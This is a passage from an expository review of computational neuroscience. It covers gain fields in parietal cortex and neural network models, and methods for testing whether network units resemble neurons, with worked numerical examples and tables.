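Both accounts so far place the nonlinearity inside single units. *A model of multiplicative neural responses in parietal cortex* (Salinas and Abbott, 1996) showed that it can also come from connections within a layer. In the model, neurons excite each other if their preferred locations are similar and inhibit each other if they are different. The inputs to each neuron only add, but the population's response approximates a product.

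A much smaller invented network shows how this can happen. Five neurons form a ring. Each fires at a rate equal to its total input, or not at all if that total is negative. A stimulus adds 3 to the input of three adjacent neurons, and a shift of gaze adds 3 to the input of all five. In the connected version, each neuron's input also increases by half the firing rate of each of its two neighbours and decreases by 0.4 times the firing rate of each of the other two neurons.

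| | Firing rates, eye input 0 | Firing rates, eye input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3, 6, 6, 6, 3 |
| With connections | 0, 5, 8, 5, 0 | 0, 10, 16, 10, 0 |

Without connections between the neurons, the shift of gaze adds 3 to every response. With connections, it exactly doubles every response, because the three active neurons amplify each other's extra input and together keep the outer two silent. With other numbers the doubling might not be exact, but the stimulus would still tend to determine which neurons fire, and the eye signal would change how strongly they fire.

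The 1988 network had no connections of this sort, so its gain fields must have come from the curve in each unit's response. Cortical neurons are densely interconnected, and their gain fields may come from either source or both. The later modelling paper *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields* calls Salinas and Abbott's work influential and notes that it relies on ordinary properties of cortical circuits. It objects to their use of linear eye-position inputs on grounds of biological plausibility.

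### Why would the property appear in single units?

Suppose a network must represent two independent quantities, x and y, in two hidden units. If the units are linear, one could represent x and the other y, or one could represent their sum and the other their difference. The next layer could recover x and y equally well either way. The task therefore doesn't require any unit to represent x or y alone, and an experimenter recording one unit at a time might find only mixtures.

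James Whittington, Will Dorrell and colleagues have argued that two biological constraints favor separate units over mixed ones: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. Let x and y each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries x alone needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from being negative. A unit that carries (x + y)/√2, which varies just as much on average, can fall as low as −1.41 and needs a constant of 1.41. If x and y are spread evenly over their ranges and a unit's energy use is measured by its average squared activity, the total for two units is 2.67 in the separate arrangement and 4.67 in the mixed one. A network that has to limit its energy use should therefore give each quantity its own unit.

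The advantage depends on which combinations of x and y occur. If x and y never take extreme values together, so that every pair lies inside a circle of radius 1, the mixture never falls below −1 and the two arrangements are equally efficient. This might matter for gain fields, because the eyes turn in all directions and there is no strong reason for them to reach extreme horizontal and vertical positions together. The slopes of parietal gain fields point in all directions, as one might expect if no pair of axes were more efficient than another.

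For retinal position and eye position, though, the energy argument counts against gain fields. The two varied independently over their full ranges in the 1988 training trials, so a hidden layer that only had to pass them on using little energy should have kept them in separate units. The Gaussian target rules this out because it requires units that combine the two. The monotonic target allows separate units, but Andersen and Zipser describe no penalty on activity that would have favoured them. Every hidden unit was connected to both kinds of input from the start, and training did not reward it for dropping either.

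### How much does a gain field reveal about training?

A unit that adds a retinal and an eye-position signal and passes the sum through a curve will almost inevitably show some gain modulation. The evoked response stays the same at every eye position only if the curve is a straight line over the range in use or one of the signals has zero weight. For the invented unit with a stimulus drive of 2 and eye inputs of 0 and 1, only a bias of −1.5 makes the evoked response the same for both eye inputs. Gain fields can also appear when the training target is not a location relative to the head. Sokoloski (2015), in *Implementing a Bayes Filter in a Neural Circuit*, trained a network to track the angle and velocity of a simulated arm and found gain fields for those two variables in its hidden layer.

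The size of the effect is more informative. If the drive and the eye input are both ten times weaker, a unit with a bias of 0 changes its evoked response by less than 1%, and one with a bias of −5 changes it by only about 10%. A network that starts with small random weights could therefore have gain fields too faint for an experimenter to notice, and training could make them noticeable by enlarging the weights. Training could also set the biases, and it could arrange the slopes and receptive fields across the population so that the network can compute the location from them at its output.

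Gain fields in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that training produced them. Retinotopic receptive fields are no evidence of learning, because the wiring guarantees that their peaks don't move. Stronger evidence would have to come from properties that the same network lacks with random weights.

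## Do gain fields survive a change of learning rule, target or input?

The 1988 network was trained with one learning rule, on one task, with one kind of input. If its gain fields depended on any of these, changing that one should remove or alter them. Several later networks differ from it in at least one of these, but most were built for other purposes and differ in more than one way.

### One payoff for every connection

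Back-propagation gives each hidden unit its own error signal, calculated from the units it feeds. In *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan kept the task and layered structure of the 1988 network but trained it with the associative reward-penalty rule, which sends a single number, the payoff r, to all the connections. The payoff is 1 when the output gives the correct head-centred location and falls towards 0 as the error grows. They suggest that an animal could get such a signal by reaching for an object and sensing how far its arm missed.

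The rule needs units that behave somewhat randomly. Each hidden or output unit has the usual sigmoid, but the result p is now only the probability that the unit fires. Its output x is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. After each trial, the weight from unit j to unit i changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ρ r (xᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ + ρλ (1 − r)(1 − xᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ

The first term makes the unit more likely to repeat its last output, in proportion to the reward. The second makes it more likely to produce the opposite output, in proportion to how far the reward fell short of its maximum. The constant ρ, typically 0.3, sets the size of the changes, and λ, typically 0.01, keeps the second term small.

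As an invented example, suppose a unit fires with probability 0.6, and the payoff is 0.9 when it fires and 0.2 when it stays silent. If the input unit is active, firing raises the weight by 0.108 and silence lowers it by 0.035. The average change is about +0.05, so firing becomes more likely. If the payoff were the same either way, the reward terms would cancel on average. The random variation therefore shows whether a unit's firing helps, without any information about the other units' errors.

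Learning was noisier than with back-propagation but took about as long. Mazzoni and colleagues then mapped each hidden unit's probability of firing at nine eye positions. The gain fields were largely planar for total activity and more varied for evoked activity, and the receptive fields were large and complex, as in the 1988 network. They again compared the units with neurons qualitatively. In a fuller account, *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation* (1991), Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan also report that an extra layer between the hidden and output layers did not change the findings.

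They also moved the weights from a network trained with one rule into a network of the other kind, which then performed the task almost as accurately. The individual weights differed, but the overall solutions were equivalent. They concluded that the gain fields are not specific to back-propagation and seem to come from the layered architecture and training with correct answers.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the test was less demanding than it looks. Both rules follow the slope of the error, which back-propagation calculates exactly and the reward-penalty rule estimates by trial and error. The hidden units also kept their sigmoids and linear eye-position inputs, so the new rule could not have produced peaked gain fields for total activity, though it might have failed to learn the task or left the gain fields too faint to notice.

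### Learning without a taught output

Gain fields can form without correct answers to learn from, so the second half of the conclusion does not hold in general. The network in *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields* has 92 input neurons, of which 71 are tuned to different eye positions and 21 to different retinal locations. Each of its 100 output neurons receives connections from a random tenth of the inputs. The modellers presented random combinations of eye position and retinal location, and the output neurons competed, so that only a small share responded strongly to each combination. Hebbian learning then adjusted the connections without a target for any output neuron.

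After training, some output neurons had peaked gain fields, and in others the gain rose steadily from one side to the other. The form depended on the eye-position inputs, which were bell-shaped here but linear in the 1988 network. When the modellers widened the bells from 10° to 25°, most output neurons changed from peaked to steadily rising gain.

A second version of the model, without learning, helps explain this. Each of its 1,491 neurons adds a Gaussian function of retinal location to a Gaussian function of eye position and applies a sigmoid. A neuron that responds most when the eyes point straight ahead has a peaked gain field. For a neuron that responds most when the eyes point 34° to one side, the gain field covers only one half of the curve, because the eyes turn no further than 35°. A straight line explained none of the first neuron's variation with eye position and 88% of the second's.

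The same mechanism produces both forms here, so the 1988 network probably lacked peaked gain fields because of its inputs. The mix of peaked and planar fields also varies between areas of the cortex. *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation* (Navarro, Mender and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier recordings from area V6A, another part of the parietal reach system, in which 73% of the gain fields were peaked and 27% planar.

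The version without learning also had a variety of gain fields, some nearly multiplicative, so training is not necessary for them. For the self-organising version, the modellers show the response curves of three neurons before and after training. The curves changed, but we can't tell from three selected neurons how many gain fields the random starting weights had already produced.

Navarro and colleagues instead built gain fields into the input neurons and tested whether head-centred neurons would form in the next layer without a teacher. Their rule, called trace learning, links inputs that occur close together in time. Animals move their eyes more often than their heads, so successive retinal images of a still object usually share a head-centred location, and the rule can tie them to the same output neuron.

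This worked when the inputs had peaked gain fields but failed when they had monotonic ones. The modellers then set the connections by hand so that the monotonic inputs did drive head-centred neurons. When they switched the learning rule on, the head-centred responses disappeared. The inputs had therefore contained the necessary information, and the standard rule had caused the failure. Modified versions of the rule succeeded. A change of learning rule can greatly affect what the brain could do with gain fields, even if it has little effect on whether they appear.

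### Other things to add together

Sokoloski trained an arm-tracking network on a different target. The network was part of a Bayes filter, which tracks a changing quantity as a probability distribution. The filter repeatedly predicts how the quantity will change and corrects the prediction with the next observation. Sokoloski fixed the correction step in advance and trained the network, which had 500 sigmoid hidden units, to make the predictions.

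The simulated arm was a pendulum that swung under gravity and random pushes. Ten neurons responded noisily to its angle and another ten to its angular velocity. Training adjusted the network to assign the highest possible probability to these neurons' next responses, so it did not need the arm's true position as a target. Compared with relying on each moment's responses alone, the trained filter improved about 90% as much as a near-optimal filter did.

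Sokoloski shows the tuning of two of the 500 hidden units. Each has a bell-shaped response to angle whose size rises or falls steadily with angular velocity. These two examples show that such tuning can occur, but not how common it is. The task is also closer to the 1988 one than it first appears because, as Sokoloski points out, the network has to add velocity to position at every step.

The same method did not always produce units like those in the brain. In another simulation, Sokoloski trained a network to follow a mouse's position on a straight track. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire at one location, but the responses of the hidden units he shows varied as a sigmoid along the track. He knew of no hippocampal neurons that respond this way and suspected that his circuit lacked some essential feature of the real one.

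*Simulating the Cortical 3D Visuomotor Transformation of Reach Depth* (Blohm, 2012) trains a network to produce the movement that brings the hand to an object in three dimensions. The network receives the retinal positions of the hand and the object, the orientation of the eyes and head, and two signals about depth. Retinal disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images, indicates how much nearer or farther something is than the point of fixation. Vergence, the angle between the two eyes, indicates how far away that point is. These inputs feed 200 hidden units, which feed 125 output units that together code the movement. After 10,000 training steps, the average error was 4.6 cm.

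In the hidden layer, vergence and the depth of the object changed the size of the responses but hardly moved the receptive fields. In the next layer, the receptive fields shifted. Changes in the size of the hidden units' responses can produce such a shift. Suppose a unit in the later layer adds the responses of two hidden units, one with a receptive field on the left and the other on the right. If an increase in vergence strengthens the right-hand unit's response and weakens the left-hand unit's, the later unit's receptive field moves to the right, even though the hidden units' receptive fields have not moved.

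Blohm also simulated an experiment in which monkeys reached for targets at several distances while the distances of the hand's starting position and the fixation point varied. In the parietal neuron he reproduces, hand distance and fixation distance both scaled the response to target distance. Most of the hidden units behaved the same way, but fixation distance had little effect on most units in the next layer. This suggests that the recorded neurons correspond to the hidden layer rather than the one after it.

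### Pictures as input

All of these networks receive an object's location in a prepared code. *Integration of allocentric and egocentric visual information* (Abedi Khoozani, Bharmauria and colleagues, 2022) uses images instead. In the experiment it models, a monkey saw a white dot and a landmark made of two crossing lines. After a delay, the landmark reappeared, sometimes 8° from its original place, and the monkey looked towards the remembered position of the dot. When the landmark had moved, the monkey's gaze landed about a third of the way from the dot's original position to where the dot would have been if it had moved too.

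The model had a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, and a layered network with 100 hidden units. The fixed filters had four orientations, similar to those that neurons in the visual cortex prefer. The layered network received the filtered images and the starting position of gaze, and had to produce the gaze shift. Trained separately on more than 20,000 trials from each of two monkeys, the model accounted for 80% and 75% of the variance in where their gaze landed on new trials. It also reproduced the partial influence of the landmark.

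Abedi Khoozani and colleagues compared the model's output units with neurons in the frontal eye fields, an area that helps to control gaze. Their result does not show whether gain fields survive a change of input from coded locations to images. The task may not require gain fields, because the images were already centred on the point of gaze and the output was the distance and direction from that point to the new one. In a flat, two-dimensional model, a network can compute this from the images alone, without the eye-position signal. A better test would combine images as input with a target defined relative to the head.

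### A network trained only to save energy

In all the gaze models so far, the modeller supplies the eye position. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) describes a network that had to compute gaze position itself, although its training objective did not include location.

The network received sequences of patches from greyscale photographs, much as an eye looks around a scene. The photographs were 256 by 256 pixels and the patches were 128 by 128. A separate model of human viewing chose the seven fixations in each sequence. Training used ten sequences for each of 48,236 photographs, and testing used another 2,051 photographs. The network also received an efference copy with each patch. This copy of the eye-movement command gave the horizontal and vertical size of the movement, but not the position of gaze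 within the photograph. The network had two layers of 2,048 units and was recurrent, meaning that its connections carried activity over from one fixation to the next.

Training minimised the average absolute preactivation, where a unit's preactivation is its summed input before the activation function is applied. Nortmann and colleagues used this average as a measure of energy consumption. They fixed the strength of the incoming image signal so that the network could not save energy by ignoring the image. The network could still save energy by sending inhibition to cancel the signal from each patch, which required predicting what the next patch would contain.

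The trained network learned to send such inhibition, aimed at the content of the place where the eye was about to land. It used less energy than it would have by cancelling an average patch, the average patch for that location or the previous patch. Shuffling the order of fixations or training without efference copies made it less efficient. Neighbouring patches often overlap, which makes part of the next one easy to predict, but the network still did better than these alternatives when Nortmann and colleagues made the patches 56% smaller.

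They then estimated absolute gaze position from the network's activity. The estimates closely matched the true positions, with an R² of 0.91 horizontally and 0.93 vertically, where 1 is a perfect match. The network had received only the separate movements, so it must have combined them over time. About 0.5% of the units carried this information.

To test whether the network used it, Nortmann and colleagues silenced the 20 units that carried the most. The correlation between the network's inhibition and the pattern that would ideally cancel the next patch fell from 0.46 to 0.05. The inhibition matched the current patch instead, with a correlation of 0.58. The damaged network was no more efficient than one trained without efference copies, whereas silencing 20 random units did no harm.

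This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on those 20 units. The random control would be stronger if its units had been as active, or as strongly connected, as those 20. Without that match, some of the damage could come from losing influential units, whatever they encoded.

The code is image-centred because it gives the position of gaze within the photograph. It does not demonstrate gain fields, since Nortmann and colleagues report no test of how a unit's response to the same patch changes with gaze position. The units that encode gaze position are more like the eye-position neurons that Andersen and Zipser used as inputs than the gain-modulated neurons they wanted to explain.

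The small number of units encoding gaze position may be evidence against gain fields in this network. James Whittington, Will Dorrell and colleagues argued that limits on energy favour representing separate quantities in separate units. Nortmann and colleagues used a different measure of energy but also found gaze position concentrated in very few units. If those units do not respond to the content of the image, the network represents the two signals separately, whereas gain-modulated units combine them. Recording the 20 units while changing the image at a fixed gaze position would show whether they respond to its content.

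### Predicting the next glimpse

Nortmann and colleagues give no decoding score for an untrained network, even though a recurrent network with random weights may also retain some trace of past movements. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with an untrained network for a related design, the glimpse prediction network. It receives an already trained vision network's description of each glimpse and learns to predict the next description. Thorat and colleagues trained versions with and without recurrence, and with and without information about the coming eye movement.

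The absolute position of gaze could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained version with both a memory and a movement signal. This was not possible before training or from the versions that lacked either one, so the gaze code in this design requires all three.

The network also stored where it had received each glimpse. Thorat and colleagues placed glimpses from unrelated scenes at the fixation points, so that knowledge of ordinary scenes could not help. When they then simulated a return to an earlier point, the network's prediction matched the glimpse it had received there.

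Thorat and colleagues also compared the networks with brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. For each network and brain region, they measured how much the responses to every pair of photographs differed, then how much of the brain's pattern of differences the network's pattern explained. In the higher visual areas that respond to objects and scenes, the best glimpse prediction network explained more than any other model they tested. Networks with the same structure did worse when trained to name the objects in a scene or to match its caption, so the advantage probably comes from predicting glimpses. Part of the lead over other vision models could come from the scoring, which used the best layer of every model but also picked the best of seven glimpses for the glimpse networks.

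However, the best match came from a recurrent network that received no eye-movement information, and gaze position could not be decoded from it in the same way. Adding eye-movement information reduced the match in the networks without recurrence. In the recurrent networks, it reduced the match for two of the three main vision networks that supplied the descriptions and increased it for the third. Thorat and colleagues call this unexpected because the same information improved the predictions.

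One reason may be that the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph, and scans made at a single eye position cannot reveal gain fields. A network may therefore match the visual cortex well on this measure without having any gain fields, and having many may not raise its score.

### Which ingredients recur?

Modellers report gain fields in networks trained by back-propagation, a broadcast payoff or Hebbian competition, and in the hardwired model, which has neither a learning rule nor a target. The targets in trained networks include a location relative to the head, a movement of the hand and the next sensory signal. In all the networks with reported gain fields, single units receive two signals, such as retinal location and eye position, and respond nonlinearly to their sum. The form of the gain field depends largely on the scaling signal. Linear eye-position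 inputs give planar fields, while bell-shaped inputs give both peaked and monotonic ones.

None of these tests removed the mixing of signals while keeping the original task. Retraining the 1988 network with a penalty on activity could do this. The monotonic output code needs no interaction between retinal and eye position, so the penalty should make separate units carry the two signals, and the gain fields should fade while the network still locates objects correctly. The Gaussian code does need an interaction, so with it the gain fields should remain. If they faded with both codes or with neither, that would count against the idea that the task's requirements explain gain fields.

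## How can one test whether a unit resembles a neuron?

The evidence for gain fields in these networks is uneven, ranging from a few selected tuning curves to percentages for whole hidden layers. Researchers can map one unit at a time, compare whole populations or interfere with a network while it works. The methods later in this list rule out more alternative explanations, but none rules out all of them.

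### Mapping a single unit

When Andersen and Zipser mapped neurons at different eye positions, they presented the stimulus eight times at each retinal location. They randomised the order, which keeps a slow drift in a neuron's firing from looking like tuning. For a hidden unit in their network, one presentation at each location is enough.

How one draws a receptive field map can affect the conclusion. Andersen and Zipser shaded their maps of hidden units only where activity exceeded half its maximum. Such a map does not show a second peak at 40% of the maximum. It also makes a receptive field seem to shrink when its gain falls, even if its shape stays the same.

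The choice of stimuli matters. Andersen and Zipser held the monkeys' heads still, so a fixed place relative to the head was also fixed relative to the body and the room. A neuron tuned to any of the three would have given the same data. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* describes a related problem in vision research. Researchers choose test images using their own visual intuition, so they may miss the patterns that neurons respond to most strongly.

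### A plane, a product or a sum?

One can fit a model to the map and measure how well it fits, rather than judge the map by eye. A plane fitted to responses at nine eye positions has three free parameters, which leaves six independent ways for the data to depart from the plane. Because a hidden unit's responses don't vary between trials, the test used for neurons would count even the slightest curvature as a significant misfit. One could add noise to the units' responses to match the noise in the neurons, then run the same test on both.

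A planar fit also uses only one retinal spot, so it cannot show how retinal position and eye position combine. For example, two invented units might both respond with 2, 6 and 2 to a stimulus at the left, centre and right of their receptive fields when the eyes point left. Relative to these values, the first unit's responses double when the eyes point to the centre and triple when they point right, while the second unit's responses increase by 2 and by 4.

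| Eye position | Multiplying unit | Adding unit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 6, 2 | 2, 6, 2 |
| Centre | 4, 12, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Right | 6, 18, 6 | 6, 10, 6 |

For a stimulus at the centre of the receptive field, the responses are 6, 12 and 18 in one unit and 6, 8 and 10 in the other. Each set of responses lies on a straight line, so both units would pass the one-dimensional version of a planar fit.

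A test of separability uses the whole table. In the multiplying unit's table, every row is a multiple of the first, so multiplying one retinal profile by one list of gains reproduces all nine numbers. Such a table has rank one. Singular value decomposition splits any table into rank-one tables. The separability score is the largest one's share of the total squared response, which is 100% for the multiplying unit.

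The adding unit's table is not rank one, because its last row is three times the first at the edges (6 against 2) but not in the middle (10 against 6). It still scores 99.2%, since the largest component accounts for 309.5 of the 312 that its squared responses add up to. In noisy recordings, nobody could distinguish this from a perfect score. The score is high because all the responses are positive and the largest component mostly captures their average level. Adding 10 to every number in the table would raise the score to 99.98%, although the unit would still only be adding.

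One can solve this problem by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each number, then adding back the mean of the whole table. The remainder is the part of the response that no sum of a retinal term and an eye-position term can explain.

| Eye position | Remainder, multiplying unit | Remainder, adding unit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.33, −2.67, 1.33 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
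| Right | −1.33, 2.67, −1.33 | 0, 0, 0 |

Noise leaves some remainder in any real recording, so researchers have to compare its size with the variation between trials. A reliable remainder rules out plain addition but does not prove multiplication, because a sigmoid applied to a sum also leaves one. A second check is to take the logarithm of every response before removing the averages. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the multiplying unit then leaves no remainder, while the adding unit does. A unit that leaves a remainder in both checks is neither a plain product nor a plain sum, though a constant background rate can also make a true product fail the second check.

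### Decoding a variable from many units

None of these tests shows what the units represent together. To find out, researchers train a decoder, often a weighted sum of the units' activities, to estimate a variable such as head-centred location. They fit the weights on some trials and test them on others, because a weighted sum can usually fit even random labels perfectly when there are at least as many units as trials.

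Good decoding shows that the information is present in a form the decoder can use, but not that the layer computed it. In the 1988 network, a decoder could estimate head-centred location from the input units alone. Decoding the Gaussian target would be more informative, because a linear decoder can recover it from the hidden layer only if some hidden units combine the retinal and eye-position signals.

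Decoding does not show how a population encodes information either. Lindsey and Issa, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, describe two ways in which a population can make an object's identity available to a linear decoder. Its responses can stay the same when other properties of the image change, or they can represent those properties along separate directions. The decoder may succeed equally well in both cases, although the units are tuned differently.

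### Comparing populations with recordings

The most direct way to compare populations is to measure the tuning of every unit and compare the whole distribution with that of the neurons. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* does this for MSTd, a brain area that responds to the patterns of visual motion an animal sees as it moves. The test included 514 patterns of rotation, and the recorded neurons typically have a single preferred direction. Unlike the neurons, several networks trained for accuracy contained units with more than one tuning peak. Convolutional networks restricted to non-negative values tended to produce single peaks, so a constraint imposed by the modeller improved the match when training for accuracy had not.

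Two other common methods compare a model with a brain without pairing individual units with neurons. Representational similarity analysis, the kind of comparison Thorat and colleagues made with brain scans, measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, in the model and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. Regression predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the responses of all the model's units and tests the predictions on new stimuli.

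Both can give a perfect score even when no unit matches any neuron. Suppose neuron A responds to one property of four stimuli and neuron B responds to another. Model unit C responds to the sum of the two properties, and model unit D responds to their difference plus a constant that keeps its activity from being negative.

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
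| 2 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

The neurons' responses, plotted with one axis per neuron, form a square with sides of 10. The model's responses form the same square, turned by 45°. The distance between the responses to any two stimuli is the same in both, so representational similarity analysis finds perfect agreement. Regression does too, because adding units C and D in the right proportions gives neuron A, and subtracting them gives neuron B. But neither unit has the tuning of either neuron, and the strongest correlation between a unit and a neuron is 0.71.

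Pouget and Sejnowski's basis functions are a less artificial example. A regression on the whole population would match a head-centred neuron very well, though none of the units had a head-centred receptive field.

These scores can also miss the property being tested. In the multiplying unit's table, the remainder that distinguishes multiplying from adding accounts for only about a tenth of the variation around the mean, so a model without gain modulation could capture the rest. *Representation Biases* describes a more general form of this problem. Networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and a comparison based on overall variance can overlook features that are weak but important for the computation.

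A network's high score for similarity to the brain may depend on only a few dimensions, each a pattern across many units. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each vision network to fewer than ten dimensions, the ones it shared most widely with other networks, with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that those with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted recordings from the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (r = 0.74). These results support shared representations, but they do not show that individual units resemble neurons.

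### Matching units one by one

In a network without nonlinearities, there is a principled reason to ignore individual units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) argues that one can rotate a layer's activity, mixing all its units, and have the next layer undo the rotation, so the tuning of any one unit would be arbitrary. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and the next layer cannot simply undo a rotation made before that step. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether units in different networks end up with the same tuning.

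Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure to answer it. For two networks of equal size, their method pairs the units one to one so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. For unequal sizes, it divides the units' weight. If one network has three units and the other six, each of the three has a weight of 1/3 to distribute and each of the six must receive 1/6. The score is

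s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that links them. For the neurons and units in the rotated square, s is 0.71.

A simpler method would match every unit to its best partner and allow several units to share one. Khosla and Williams show how this can mislead with an example in which networks X and Y have three units each, with nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all six. Best-partner matching scores X against Z and Y against Z at 1, which could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that X and Y are alike. It also favours large networks, because they have more possible partners. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with each, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in the other network.

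To test whether the units' own axes matter, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activity and recomputed the score. The score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened with image networks that started from different random weights, had different architectures or were trained on different images. A distance-based measure of representational similarity would not have changed.

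They also compared four image-classifying networks with brain scans of four people who had each seen 1,000 photographs three times. Regression gave similar results across the networks and visual regions. With soft matching, the convolutional networks scored higher than the transformers in the ventral stream, the pathway thought to support object recognition, and all the networks matched that pathway better than two others. Many neuroscientists expected these results, which is encouraging but does not independently prove that soft matching, the stricter measure, is right. The scans measure voxels, small blocks of tissue that contain very many neurons, so a match to a voxel is not a match to a single neuron.

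Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the method to several kinds of neural data. They report consistent axes across individuals, across networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, offer another measure sensitive to the axes of tuning.

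In language models the effect is weaker. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They chose each unit's best partner on one set of sentences and measured the correlation on another. When they compared one model with the rest, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original units scored higher in all 12 pairs. Random rotation also lowered the correlation with brain scans of people reading, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. In comparisons with other models, a rotation optimised for the match did much better than the original units. Best-partner matching is less of a problem here because rotating a model doesn't change its number of units.

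De Varda and colleagues also separate the claim that a unit's tuning recurs in other networks from the claim that it follows a property people have a name for. People tend to merge these claims when they call a unit "meaningful", but either can be true without the other. Soft matching tests only for recurrence, so an experimenter who wants to know whether a unit has a gain field still has to vary eye position.

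Axes might recur across networks because they are useful. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks to classify images, rewarding some for matching a reference network's axes and others for avoiding them. The matching networks classified images more accurately for every layer tested. This result fits that explanation, but the soft matching score used for the reward also falls when two networks carry different information. The second group may therefore have done worse because it had to avoid useful information as well as particular axes.

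*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which the looser comparison would be enough. If networks are sufficiently minimal and solve a sufficiently hard task, a linear match between adjacent layers implies that the individual units match too. The 1988 task with the monotonic output code seems unlikely to be hard enough, because a network can solve it without a hidden layer.

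One benchmark for how closely a unit should match a neuron is the agreement between brains. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* compares responses to individual images in regions that prefer faces, bodies or places. Across eight people and 515 images, the median correlations between people were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.01 (correcting for noise can push a value slightly above 1). A network unit that merely responds more, on average, to faces than to other things falls far short of that standard. However, these correlations use averages over whole regions, and single neurons would agree less.

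### Silencing units and swapping their activity

Ablation removes or silences units to test whether the network's behaviour depends on them, whereas the methods described so far only involve observing units. Nortmann and colleagues used ablation on their gaze network. The network probably uses the supposed gain-modulated units to locate objects if silencing them ruins localisation and silencing other units does not.

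The result of silencing a unit depends on how one silences it. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.6 on every trial and its weight to an output unit is 2. The unit carries no information about location because its activity never changes, but setting it to zero lowers the output unit's input by 1.2 and may cause errors. Setting it to its average activity changes nothing. Silencing can also make a useful unit seem unimportant, because performance may not suffer if another unit does the same job.

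Even a clean ablation does not show which property of a unit matters. As Khosla and Williams note, most hidden units have no clear meaning, yet networks depend on them. To test the gain field, one could remove only what remains of the unit's response after subtracting row and column means. For the invented multiplying unit, the first row would change from 2, 6, 2 to 0.67, 8.67, 0.67. The unit's average response to each retinal position and each eye position would stay the same, but it would no longer combine them nonlinearly. This should harm the 1988 network much more with the Gaussian output code than with the monotonic one.

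Replacing hidden units' activity with their activity on another input allows more specific predictions. Suppose that in the first input, an object is 10° right of the centre of gaze and the eyes point 20° left, so the object is 10° left of straight ahead. In the second, the object is at the centre of gaze and the eyes point 20° right, so the object is 20° right of straight ahead. A researcher runs the network on the second input but gives some hidden units the activity they had on the first.

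| What the replaced units carry | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the output uses | 20° right |
| Eye position only | 20° left |
| Retinal position only | 30° right |
| Head-centred location | 10° left |

The four possibilities give four different answers, whereas ablation might produce an error in three of these cases without showing which one holds. Replacing the whole hidden layer would always give 10° left, because the output has no other source of information, so the test is informative only if some of the units are replaced. If the units have gain fields, each carries a mixture of retinal and eye position, and replacing some of them may give an answer between these four. It may also produce a combination of activities that never occurs in normal use, and the network's response to that combination could be misleading.

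Researchers can silence or stimulate neurons in animals, but they cannot make a whole population repeat its exact activity from another trial. A causal test in the network therefore shows how the network works, but the evidence that it resembles the brain still comes mainly from recordings and weaker interventions.

### How selection can create a resemblance

A sound test can still mislead if researchers select which results to report. About 7% of random data sets passed Andersen and colleagues' test for gain fields, so about 35 units would pass by chance in a network of 500 units with no gain fields, and a paper could show only those. Andersen and Zipser avoided this problem by showing gain-field results for all nine hidden units of a simulation, although they showed receptive-field maps at different eye positions for only four.

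Searching for the best match has a similar effect. If 1,000 units respond at random to 20 stimuli, the one that best matches a given neuron will typically correlate with it at about 0.67. On new stimuli, the correlation should fall to about zero.

Selecting units can be legitimate when the purpose is different. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* analysed the 126 most face-selective of the 4,096 units in one layer of the image network AlexNet, to see how units with a single encoding axis would behave in its analysis. The selection suits that purpose, but it cannot show how common face-selective units are.

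Researchers can also get the result they hope for through their choice of threshold. The share of planar gain fields in area 7a, for example, depended on how strictly one defined "planar". A modeller who sees the units' scores before choosing a threshold can pick one that brings the network's share closer to the share found in neurons. The same applies to grid scores, which measure how closely a firing map resembles a triangular lattice.

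Testing only the expected variable is a mistake that is harder to notice. If the eyes usually point towards the object in the test trials, eye position and head-centred location will be correlated, and a unit that responds only to eye position will seem tuned to head-centred location. Varying the two independently would show which one the unit responds to. Testing other plausible variables would guard against the problem in Zipser's spot-copying network, whose units looked like orientation detectors.

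### A checklist

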